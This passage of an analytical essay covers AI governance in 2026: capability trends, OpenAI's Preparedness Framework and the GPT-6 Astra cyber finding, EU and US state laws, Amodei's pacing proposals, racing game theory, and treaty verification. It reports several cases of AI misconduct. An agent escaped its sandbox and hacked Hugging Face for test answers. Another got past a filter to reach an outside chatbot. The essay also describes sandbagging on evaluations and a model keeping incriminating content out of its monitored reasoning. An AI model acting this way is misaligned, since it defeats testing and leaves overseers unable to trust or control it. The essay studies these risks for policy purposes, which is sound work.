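METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, gives models tasks that it has also timed skilled people on. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, this rose from under four minutes for GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5. But the rate depends on the period. The same figures implied a doubling every 89 days since 2024 and about every 196 days since 2019, while AISI and Anthropic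 have since given estimates of about four months. Over a year, these rates multiply the time horizon by very different amounts:

2^(365/196) ≈ 3.6

2^(12/4) = 8

2^(365/89) ≈ 17

METR has also become less confident in its measurements. In March 2026 it corrected its method, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. In May it warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours. The trend is therefore much harder to interpret and extend than it seemed in January.

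Neither measure would have helped anyone foresee particular events. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* describes how an agent (a model that acts on its own over many steps) used an unknown flaw to escape its test environment and reach the internet. It then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the solutions to the test. About 700 agents eventually took part. Researchers had discussed such escapes for years, but nobody had predicted this one.

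Forecasters have often underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict, asked when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. People with strong forecasting records gave about a 2% chance that this would happen by July 2025, when it did, and AI specialists gave about 9%. In 2026 FRI said that recent test results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress. Its June 2026 survey gave a median date of 2050 for AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at mostly non-physical work, assuming it arrives this century. Nobody can check that forecast yet, and people who underestimate test results may still be right about how long it takes to automate whole jobs.

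Others have expected too much. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because machines would soon read scans better, but hospitals still need plenty of radiologists. Since predictions have been wrong in both directions, it would be foolish to base a policy on one predicted date.

### Rules triggered by evidence

Popper's argument would be nearly decisive against a government trying to decide today, once and for all, what companies may do with AI in 2035. It has much less force against a conditional rule that requires a developer to take certain steps if tests show that its model can do a certain thing. Health officials similarly write quarantine rules without knowing where the next epidemic will start. Like them, anyone who writes a conditional rule for AI still has to think of the danger in advance, notice it early enough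 and be able to respond in time.

Leading AI companies have published such rules, usually called safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangerous abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. It defines two levels for each, High and Critical. A model is Critical for cyberattacks if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

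The first stage of testing is automated, with scores set in advance that suggest a model may have reached a level. If a model gets such a score, or there is other cause for doubt, specialists can investigate further in a second stage. The testers use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses requests, and they treat the result as a lower bound on its abilities, since others may later find better ways to draw them out. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them.

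The framework also sets the consequences in advance. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. Until the company has specified those safeguards, the framework requires it to "halt further development".

Regular trends are useful here, even though they can't show which danger will come next, because they suggest how much margin a rule needs. If an ability doubles every four months and the developer tests for it every six, between tests it can grow by a factor of

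2^(6/4) ≈ 2.8

so the developer should either set the threshold at about a third of the dangerous level or test more often. This is only a rough guide. No single number measures danger, and one skill can improve much faster than the average.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI first used its Critical threshold in August 2026, for the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, says the company had concluded the night before, after a few days of test results, that it could not rule out the Critical level. Without waiting for proof, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all the model's work as an agent.

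OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into attacks. Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In other tests, it took over a computer after a well-protected browser opened a file. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra had met the threshold.

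By then OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes tighter isolation from the internet and monitoring that used about a fifth as much computation as the work it covered. It also describes a pause in some training, prompted by the Hugging Face incident and the finding about Astra. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but initially restricted its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

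The episode is good evidence that people can prepare rules for abilities that don't exist yet. OpenAI had defined the Critical level at least sixteen months before it had a model that met it, and the definition was clear enough to act on. The company spent time and money on its response, and it announced new restrictions less than a day after the finding.

The rule worked less well in other respects. The 2025 framework said OpenAI expected to update it before any model became Critical, but on 18 August, when Astra was already under suspicion, the company was still planning the revision. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that most of the document dated back to 2023. The instruction to halt development is also open to interpretation. OpenAI stopped some work on Astra and continued the rest under new controls. This complied with the instruction if the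 company had already specified adequate safeguards, but outsiders have no good way to check whether it had.

More seriously, the Hugging Face break-in happened before OpenAI had rated any model Critical. OpenAI says Astra wasn't involved. It believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack, but it hadn't applied them in the test. Testing for dangerous abilities can be dangerous, because testers remove a model's safeguards to see what it can do. OpenAI has since changed its procedures. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says a model must pass a safety review before each new stage of use, and that frontier training should take place without live internet access.

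OpenAI decided all of this itself. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the government of the delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). If OpenAI had ignored its threshold, it isn't clear that the government could have made it comply.

### What the law requires

The European Union has the strongest legal powers. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Developers of very capable models must monitor them after release, report serious incidents and have outside experts test the models.

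So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. Its AI Office, which supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. When Hardwareluxx covered the dispute in October, the Commission had neither found a violation nor imposed a penalty. In November the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents they had had, which models were involved and which incidents took place in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the companies had reported incidents but that officials lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents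 are doing, and that formal investigations were possible.

The European Commission may not have the power to act early enough. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think the AI Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official answered that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply if a model escapes its test environment and affects the European market, as happened with Hugging Face. Even on that broad reading, the law would apply only after an escape, which is late if the aim is to prevent escapes.

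Three American states have passed laws that rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state can also fine a company that breaks its own framework, which makes the company's voluntary promises enforceable. The law has already influenced what companies publish. In May, OpenAI (2026) issued a document explaining how its practices fit California's law and the European code of practice.

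New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that the count includes later training as well as the original run. Developers must report a critical incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that they must also send the state a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. This requirement addresses the gap in the European rules, at least on paper, since the Hugging Face attack came from inside a developer's own testing programme. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which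 is small for companies with that much revenue.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* says the Illinois law's requirements are similar to California's, plus independent audits. Nobody can enforce either law before then, although New York has opened a registration website and its attorney general has announced an AI enforcement unit.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that disclosure laws were the right place to start. He cites Collingridge's dilemma and says that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could see that serious risks were likely, but not what form they would take or how to test for them. Detailed legislation might have burdened companies without addressing the real dangers, so Anthropic supported disclosure, hoping it would provide the evidence for more precise laws later. By June 2026 Amodei believed that evidence had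 arrived, largely because of what Mythos Preview could do in cybersecurity.

Anthropic's CEO proposed that a government agency or government-authorized private testers be required to test models above a compute threshold. They would look for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk in any of these areas, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* called his ideas far more ambitious than anything Washington was seriously considering, and expected critics to accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would protect its own position. That suspicion is reasonable, since established companies can afford testing more easily than new ones. But a compute threshold would spare most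 small developers, and a company's interest in a rule doesn't show that the rule is bad.

### Slow laws and flexible promises

Laws move slowly compared with AI. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, nine months before it takes effect. If time horizons double every four months, they grow in those nine months by a factor of

2^(9/4) ≈ 4.8

Gov. Hochul announced the first full-time hire for New York's new AI oversight office only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Amodei estimates that even recent moves towards regulation are at least a year behind the technology.

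Legislators can reduce this problem by writing duties that don't depend on a particular danger. New York's law requires large developers to keep assessing catastrophic risks and to review their frameworks every year, so it doesn't need an amendment each time a model gains a new capability. But the company then decides much of what the rule means.

Companies can also loosen their own rules. OpenAI once said it would not release any model above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's revised framework dropped this limit and allowed the company to consider releasing even a Critical model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI must first confirm the rival's release, announce any reduction in safeguards, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. But OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these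 conditions. Anthropic also weakened its rules in 2026, when it dropped a pledge to pause.

A company can also set the threshold too high. The online critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the High cyber level vague and the Critical level extremely high, and warned that AI could greatly strengthen human hackers before it automated their work. Astra reached the Critical level anyway, but the criticism still holds because models below that level could already do harm. A law like California's can hold a company to its published framework, but a badly chosen threshold stays in place until someone with the power to change it does so.

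### Models that recognise tests

The most difficult objection is that tests can miss a danger. A working attack on a real browser is close to proof that a model can attack browsers. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the testers may have given the model poor tools or stopped too soon. Conditional rules are therefore more reliable when a test finds a danger than when it finds none.

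Using several tests helps only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three tests has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three miss it is

0.3³ ≈ 3%

but if all three would fail for the same reason, it remains 30%. A model that recognises tests and deliberately does badly on them, which researchers call sandbagging, would provide exactly such a reason.

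There are signs that a model could hide its abilities during testing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform undetected when researchers instructed it to. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of recognising tests. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, points out that OpenAI's own biology tests found little progress over the earlier model, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. He suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and deliberately underperformed. The evaluators may instead have measured different skills, and another outside group found improvements in some areas and declines in others. Still, a rule that relied only on OpenAI's results could have missed whatever Sequitur found.

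The same doubt applies to tests of behaviour. In 56% of simulations based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task, while Astra never did. OpenAI regards this as progress, and it may be, but a model might behave equally well if it knew researchers were watching.

Under OpenAI's framework, if a model may be sandbagging, testers should either find a way around it or assume a cautious upper limit for the model's abilities. Monitors can also read a model's written reasoning, though OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote there and less likely to include anything incriminating. Other detectors examine a model's internal activity. Reports of real incidents provide evidence that doesn't depend on tests, but only after something has gone wrong.

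A stricter reply is to reverse the burden of proof and keep a model isolated until its developer can give positive evidence that wider use is safe. OpenAI moved partly in this direction in 2026 by requiring safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe for a given use. Such a rule doesn't require anyone to foresee what a model will do, but developers must sometimes hold back a valuable model they can't yet show is safe, while rivals with looser rules release theirs.

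## Whether rivals can agree to hold back

The argument's fourth premise is that if one party stops, its rivals go on. A company that holds back a valuable model may lose customers to a rival, and a country that holds back its companies may fall behind another country. Amodei made this case forcefully in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He wrote that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company doesn't follow it, others will do so almost as fast, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian states would keep going. He saw no way to persuade those states to stop, because the technology is so valuable and nobody can enforce an agreement. Quartz notes that he called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap".

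Eight months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, told AI companies, including his own, to slow down.

### What Amodei changed his mind about

Two developments had convinced Amodei. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

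He also said he had seen little sense in the pause proposed in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. Studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two of work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as people intend, could greatly reduce the risk.

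His plan has three steps. First, each leading company lets outside evaluators work inside it with the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, which would require government help because competition law may forbid such agreements. Finally, democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, this last step has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause.

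In January, Amodei had called even a substantial slowdown untenable and recommended limited rules while people looked for evidence that would justify stronger ones. By September he thought a slowdown was necessary and that he had the evidence. He had also become more willing to negotiate. As late as June, The Decoder described his idea of cooperation as mainly an alliance of democracies that used supply chains and export controls to wall themselves off.

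Amodei did not change his mind about stopping. His September essay says that pacing "does not mean halting" training or technical progress, and TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports that he considers a worldwide pause unlikely. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". It gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not get there first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first concerns whether anyone can control AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks him to say whether he would want a pause that every relevant country joined. If he would not, his real objection is something other than the behaviour of rivals.

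According to Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), Amodei would also have democracies slow down only by the length of the American lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If the lead is six months and the follower keeps up its pace, the leader can work at half speed for a year before the follower catches up, which gives it six extra months. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have trailed by roughly four to eight months on general tests. A lead of that size is too short to provide the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for.

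Amodei wants to lengthen the lead with tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. The lead could also last longer because followers who learn from the leader's models and methods slow down when the leader does. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei allows, especially when measured by how far China would push the frontier after catching up. If Mowshowitz is right, rivals would still go on, but more slowly, and the fourth premise would be somewhat weaker.

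Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he complains that Amodei never says what China would be ahead in, or how a somewhat better model would produce military domination. A country needs factories, minerals and trained engineers to make drones, however good its software is. He also cites a 2025 warning that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to human-level AI, they might act against Taiwan before the advantage became permanent. A longer lead gives Americans more time to be careful but may also make China hurry.

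### Racing as a game

Game theorists study such choices by writing down what each side gets from each outcome. Suppose two rival companies or countries each decide whether to restrain themselves or race. The numbers below are the payoffs for one of them.

| | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 or 2 | 1 |

Whether rivals can agree to hold back depends a great deal on what racing alone is worth. Suppose it is worth 4. A developer that races then gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Racing is better in both cases, and the rival reasons the same way. Both race and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they could have had by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and people who say that rivals will never stop usually have something like it in mind.

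But racing alone might be worth only 2, because the winner can't control what it has built. Then each side does best by copying the other. If p is the probability that the rival restrains itself, restraint pays 3p on average, while racing pays 2p + (1 − p). Restraint is at least as good when

3p ≥ 2p + (1 − p), which means p ≥ ½

This is called an assurance game. Neither side needs a threat of punishment to hold back, only enough confidence that the other will.

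In the prisoner's dilemma, confidence in the rival makes things worse, since a trusting rival is the one worth cheating. An agreement there needs a penalty. A party that breaks it gains 4 − 3 = 1. If the others detect the violation with probability q and then impose a penalty of s, cheating pays 4 − qs on average, so the agreement holds when

qs ≥ 1

If inspectors would catch one violation in five, the penalty has to be at least 5, more than the whole value of winning. If they would catch four in five, 1.25 is enough. Good inspection therefore makes mild penalties workable, and those are the only kind that one great power is likely to accept from another.

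When qs reaches 2, racing alone is worth 4 − 2 = 2, and the prisoner's dilemma has become an assurance game. Enforcement and a shared fear of losing control thus both make racing alone less attractive, so more of one can make up for less of the other. But no police force has authority over countries, so the other party usually has to impose the penalty, through sanctions or by resuming the race. If the cheat already has an unbeatable advantage by the time anybody notices, s is close to zero.

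### Which game it is

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, then disputes the payoffs. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) It argues that supporters of racing may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that when one side races, the other becomes more likely to race. Someone who treats the rival's decision as fixed will miss this effect on the rival.

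In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) worked out when a state would pause for purely selfish reasons. One of them is Aguirre, whose institute has called for a ban on superintelligence. No journal had reviewed the paper when they posted it. In their game, two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth −C, where C may be greater than 1 because being dead could be worse than winning is good. The other variables are the gap between the two states, how much better it is to win than to lose safely, and how uncertain the technology is. They put the chance of catastrophe from racing at 15%, based on their own reading of several surveys of AI researchers.

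A stripped-down version shows where such thresholds come from. Suppose the states are equally capable, the loser gets nothing, and a state that races against a paused rival always wins. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely in the end, which is worth 0.5. A state that races alone can expect

0.85 − 0.15C

This falls below 0.5 once C is greater than about 2.3. So if both states think a catastrophe would be at least two and a half times as bad as winning would be good, neither gains by breaking a joint pause. If losing safely is worth 0.3 instead of nothing, the pause is worth 0.65 and the threshold drops to about 1.3. In Roussel and colleagues' fuller model, a smaller advantage for the winner also leaves more room for a stable pause. But the threshold rises sharply when the risk is lower. With a 5% chance of catastrophe, it is 9 if losing safely is again worth nothing.

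Anyone who thinks superintelligence could kill everybody would put C well above even 9. But a high C only sustains a joint pause that already exists. If the rival is already racing, a state faces the same 15% chance of catastrophe whether it pauses or races, but it will lose if it pauses and might win if it races. C cancels out of the comparison, so racing looks better however terrible the catastrophe would be. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similarly bleak result with a different model, in which players race as if the danger weren't there.

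The cancellation assumes that a second racer adds no danger, which is doubtful. Two close competitors have more reason to cut corners than one developer with a comfortable lead, and a second project adds more ways for something to go wrong. If a state can lower the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 15% by staying out, C matters again, and a state that fears catastrophe enough will stay out even while its rival races.

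The four outcomes in the Roussel paper correspond to these possibilities: both states pause, both race, each would pause if it trusted the other, or the leader pauses while the follower sprints to overtake it. The New Indian Express places Amodei's plan in the last group, which the Roussel paper calls Subversion, because he expects China to continue and tries to hold it back by limiting its chips. The newspaper objects that in the model a follower gives up racing when it becomes more afraid of catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. This objection is too strong, since the gap between the states is one of the model's variables and a follower with no prospect of winning has little reason to sprint. The newspaper's better complaint is about proportion. By its count, Amodei devotes three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident information with Beijing, which is the easiest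 way to change what the Chinese government fears.

All these models depend on what leaders believe the payoffs are. Roussel and colleagues think the fear of losing control is growing. They point to a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it, and to polls in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. This evidence, however, is about scientists and voters rather than leaders. President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has said that nothing else would matter if China took the lead. Leaders who think this way assume that the winner takes everything, and a pause is hardest to sustain under that assumption.

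Chinese leaders may not see it that way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that so far only Washington has promoted the idea of a race to superintelligence. Critics of a moratorium, quoted by Roussel and colleagues, cite Alibaba as a counterexample. Soon after the 2025 statement, its chief executive announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. Alibaba's plan isn't government policy, but the Chinese government has shown little sign of wanting to stop its companies.

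### What rivals know about each other

In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a model that suggests rivals would be less safe if they knew more about each other's progress. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) sets out the model's rules. Every team has some capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. A team's level of safety is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds the technology, and if there is a disaster, everyone gets nothing.

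Take two teams, each of which is equally likely to have any capability from 0 to 2, and suppose that both consider losing as bad as a disaster. The rules then give these results:

| What a team knows | Safety it chooses | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 1 | 0 |
| Its own capability only | Half its capability | 33% |
| Both capabilities | The leader chooses its lead, up to 1 | 42% |

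A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rival's can't tell whether cutting safety would win it the race, and the added danger outweighs the possible gain. If it knows only its own capability, it gives up some safety for a better chance of winning. The winner's capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3. When both teams know each other's capability, the leader has to finish just ahead of a follower that has dropped all precautions, so its safety can't exceed its lead. If the lead is 0.1, safety is also 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%. Races with a very long lead don't offset the close ones, because safety can't go above 1.

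AI companies publish test scores with every new AI system and are usually within months of each other, which is uncomfortably close to the last row. The model leaves out some important things, though. Its teams can't make agreements, nobody punishes a team for dropping precautions, and each team moves only once. Parties to an agreement need to know whether the others are keeping it, which is different from knowing how close they are to winning. The model is a reason to design inspections that show whether each party is complying but reveal as little as possible about its progress. Governments and companies would also want this to protect their secrets.

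### What inspectors would have to check

Verification means checking that the parties to an agreement keep it. It raises q in the prisoner's dilemma. Verifying an AI agreement requires answering several questions at once.

The easiest thing to verify is how many AI chips each country has. Each would declare its chips and their locations, and inspectors would compare the declarations with manufacturers' sales records and visit the data centres. Location checks on the chips would help.

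Then inspectors would have to find out what the chips are doing, which is much easier from inside a data centre. Thousands of chips working on one large training run constantly exchange data, while a small group of chips can answer a customer without help from the rest. A treaty could therefore limit the speed of the connections between groups. Alternatively, the operator could keep a sealed record of everything its chips do, and inspectors could pick pieces at random and repeat the calculations on a computer that both sides trust. If 1% of the pieces conceal forbidden work, the chance that a sample of 300 includes at least one of them is

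1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

so even modest sampling could give a high q. This works only if the inspectors can recognise forbidden work when they see it and if the record covers every chip in the building. Engineers still have to build and test such systems at full scale, and a country that distrusts its rival will also distrust the rival's equipment.

Researchers at MIRI have written out the full text of a treaty along these lines. The United States and China would lead it, and it would last until people could develop superintelligence safely. It would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a sixth of what Epoch AI estimates Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, and would put runs above 10²² under supervision. Anyone with more computing power than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to register it and accept monitoring. At the 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second used earlier, sixteen chips would need

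10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds

or about five years to reach the limit, so a group small enough to escape registration couldn't do much damage with present methods.

The largest gap is undeclared chips. About 800 of them running for a year could perform 10²⁵ operations, ten times the limit. The central estimate for chips smuggled into China in 2024 alone was 140,000, and inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of those to rule out a hidden run of that size. Satellite pictures and electricity bills may expose a huge data centre, but 800 chips fit in an ordinary industrial building. Detecting them would depend on traditional intelligence work and on insiders reporting the secret project.

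Research is even harder to restrict. Better methods would gradually undermine any fixed limit, so the MIRI draft also prohibits research that would bring superintelligence closer or make violations harder to detect. This is an attempt to control ideas, and Russell's point about mathematicians at whiteboards fully applies to it. Governments could close laboratories, watch the few thousand people with the most relevant skills and protect whistleblowers, but they would still miss some of the work. Without large experiments, though, a secret group would struggle to tell which of its ideas were good.

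The drafters acknowledge that under the treaty countries would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspectors might leak secrets, and the powers it creates could help an authoritarian government. They think a race to superintelligence would be worse. Someone who puts the danger at 1%, or who fears a powerful inspectorate more than powerful AI, could reasonably disagree.

Negotiators can also limit an agreement to what they can check. The New Indian Express gives the example of the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space but allowed them underground, where other countries couldn't reliably detect them. Amodei's model for limiting the speed of self-improvement is SALT, the American and Soviet talks that capped the number of missiles. The newspaper objects that satellites can count missiles, but nobody has built a tool to measure how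 fast self-improvement is happening. Toda Peace Institute draws a more hopeful lesson from arms control and wants the United Nations to start work now on verification that can work between rivals who don't trust each other.

Amodei's evaluators are a first attempt at verification within one country. They could check whether a company follows its stated procedures, and he compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, answers that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. The New Indian Express adds that bank examiners work for the regulator, while the AI company invites its evaluators, signs their contract and keeps a narrow power to redact what they publish. Mowshowitz says companies have given evaluators less access than an employee would have, because they also want to protect their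 intellectual property. Evaluators of this kind raise q somewhat, but qs stays near zero as long as s does.

### What rivals did in 2026

Events in 2026 tested some of this. The ability to stop is separate from the willingness to stop, because a government or company that refuses to do something may still be able to do it.

The Hugging Face break-in was a failure to control machines and by itself shows neither. OpenAI's response is more informative. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, and it kept its largest planned such run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in another training run got past a filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and within days said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models where tools were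 involved. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model didn't reliably keep to what it was authorized to do. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

These pauses show that two of the leading AI companies could switch off valuable work within days of deciding to, despite intense commercial pressure. They show only a limited willingness to hold back, because each company stopped to repair its own systems and intended to start again. OpenAI has since produced GPT-6.2 Astra. Neither company made its pause conditional on the other's, so the pauses do not show whether rivals can hold back together.

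Anthropic had already shown that a company can be unwilling to stop alone. In February it rewrote its safety policy and dropped a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A player in an assurance game behaves this way when it thinks the others will probably race, and the behavior isn't evidence of whether Anthropic could stop.

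The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI endorsed Amodei's September essay within two days of its publication. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI was more guarded. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports his view that research was unlikely to slow down but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. The endorsements show some willingness to hold back if others do too. They were also easy to give, since, as The New Indian Express remarks, none of the three named a rate.

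Altman's promise does support Amodei's claim that restraint can spread, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, the company asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If so, the fourth premise has an exception, because rivals sometimes copy a company that holds back. So far the exception covers practices that require little sacrifice. Amodei admits that the effect is stronger when the company setting the example is in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the field. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic is racing both to improve safety and to stay in the lead, and that the safety it is aiming for isn't good enough to justify the race for the lead.

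On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and it doesn't require anyone to slow down. It shows that rivals can sign the same document, but not that they are able or willing to stop.

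Trump himself had refused to slow AI development. He called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. His refusal is the clearest evidence on record of unwillingness to slow down, though people often mistake it for evidence of inability. The New Indian Express reports that in August, a proposal for an industry body that would regulate its own members failed after the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI telephoned him. They said it would entrench the three leading laboratories. They may have been right, but the failure was still a matter of choice, because Trump could have let the proposal go ahead if he had wanted to.

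After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular exchange that it called the Super Intelligence Dialogue, with another round due by November. China's statement called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Both governments were willing to talk, but neither offered to limit anything. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. That reaction isn't surprising, because the plan asks China to cooperate on safety while the United States tightens its chip controls. Still, an incident channel may be worth more than it seems, since Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before they capped their missiles.

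### A speed limit

At the end of November, Amodei made his proposals more concrete in a second essay, which outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. By then evaluators had begun working inside Anthropic.

*AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports two steps Anthropic took without waiting for the law. The company will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

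A waiting period answers part of the complaint about the missing speedometer. Nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement from outside, but an evaluator inside the company can look up the date on which a model was finished and the date on which it began work on its successor. The rule also tightens automatically as AI speeds up research. If a company takes 120 days to produce each generation, a 14-day wait slows it by about 10%, and a 90-day wait by 43%. If AI shortens the work to 30 days, the same waits slow it by about a third and by three quarters:

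30 ÷ (30 + 14) ≈ 0.68

30 ÷ (30 + 90) = 0.25

However fast the machines become, a 90-day wait allows at most four generations a year. A company could try to get around it by making many small changes and claiming that none counts as a new model, or by using the waiting time for other work on the successor. The law would have to define a new model well enough to prevent this.

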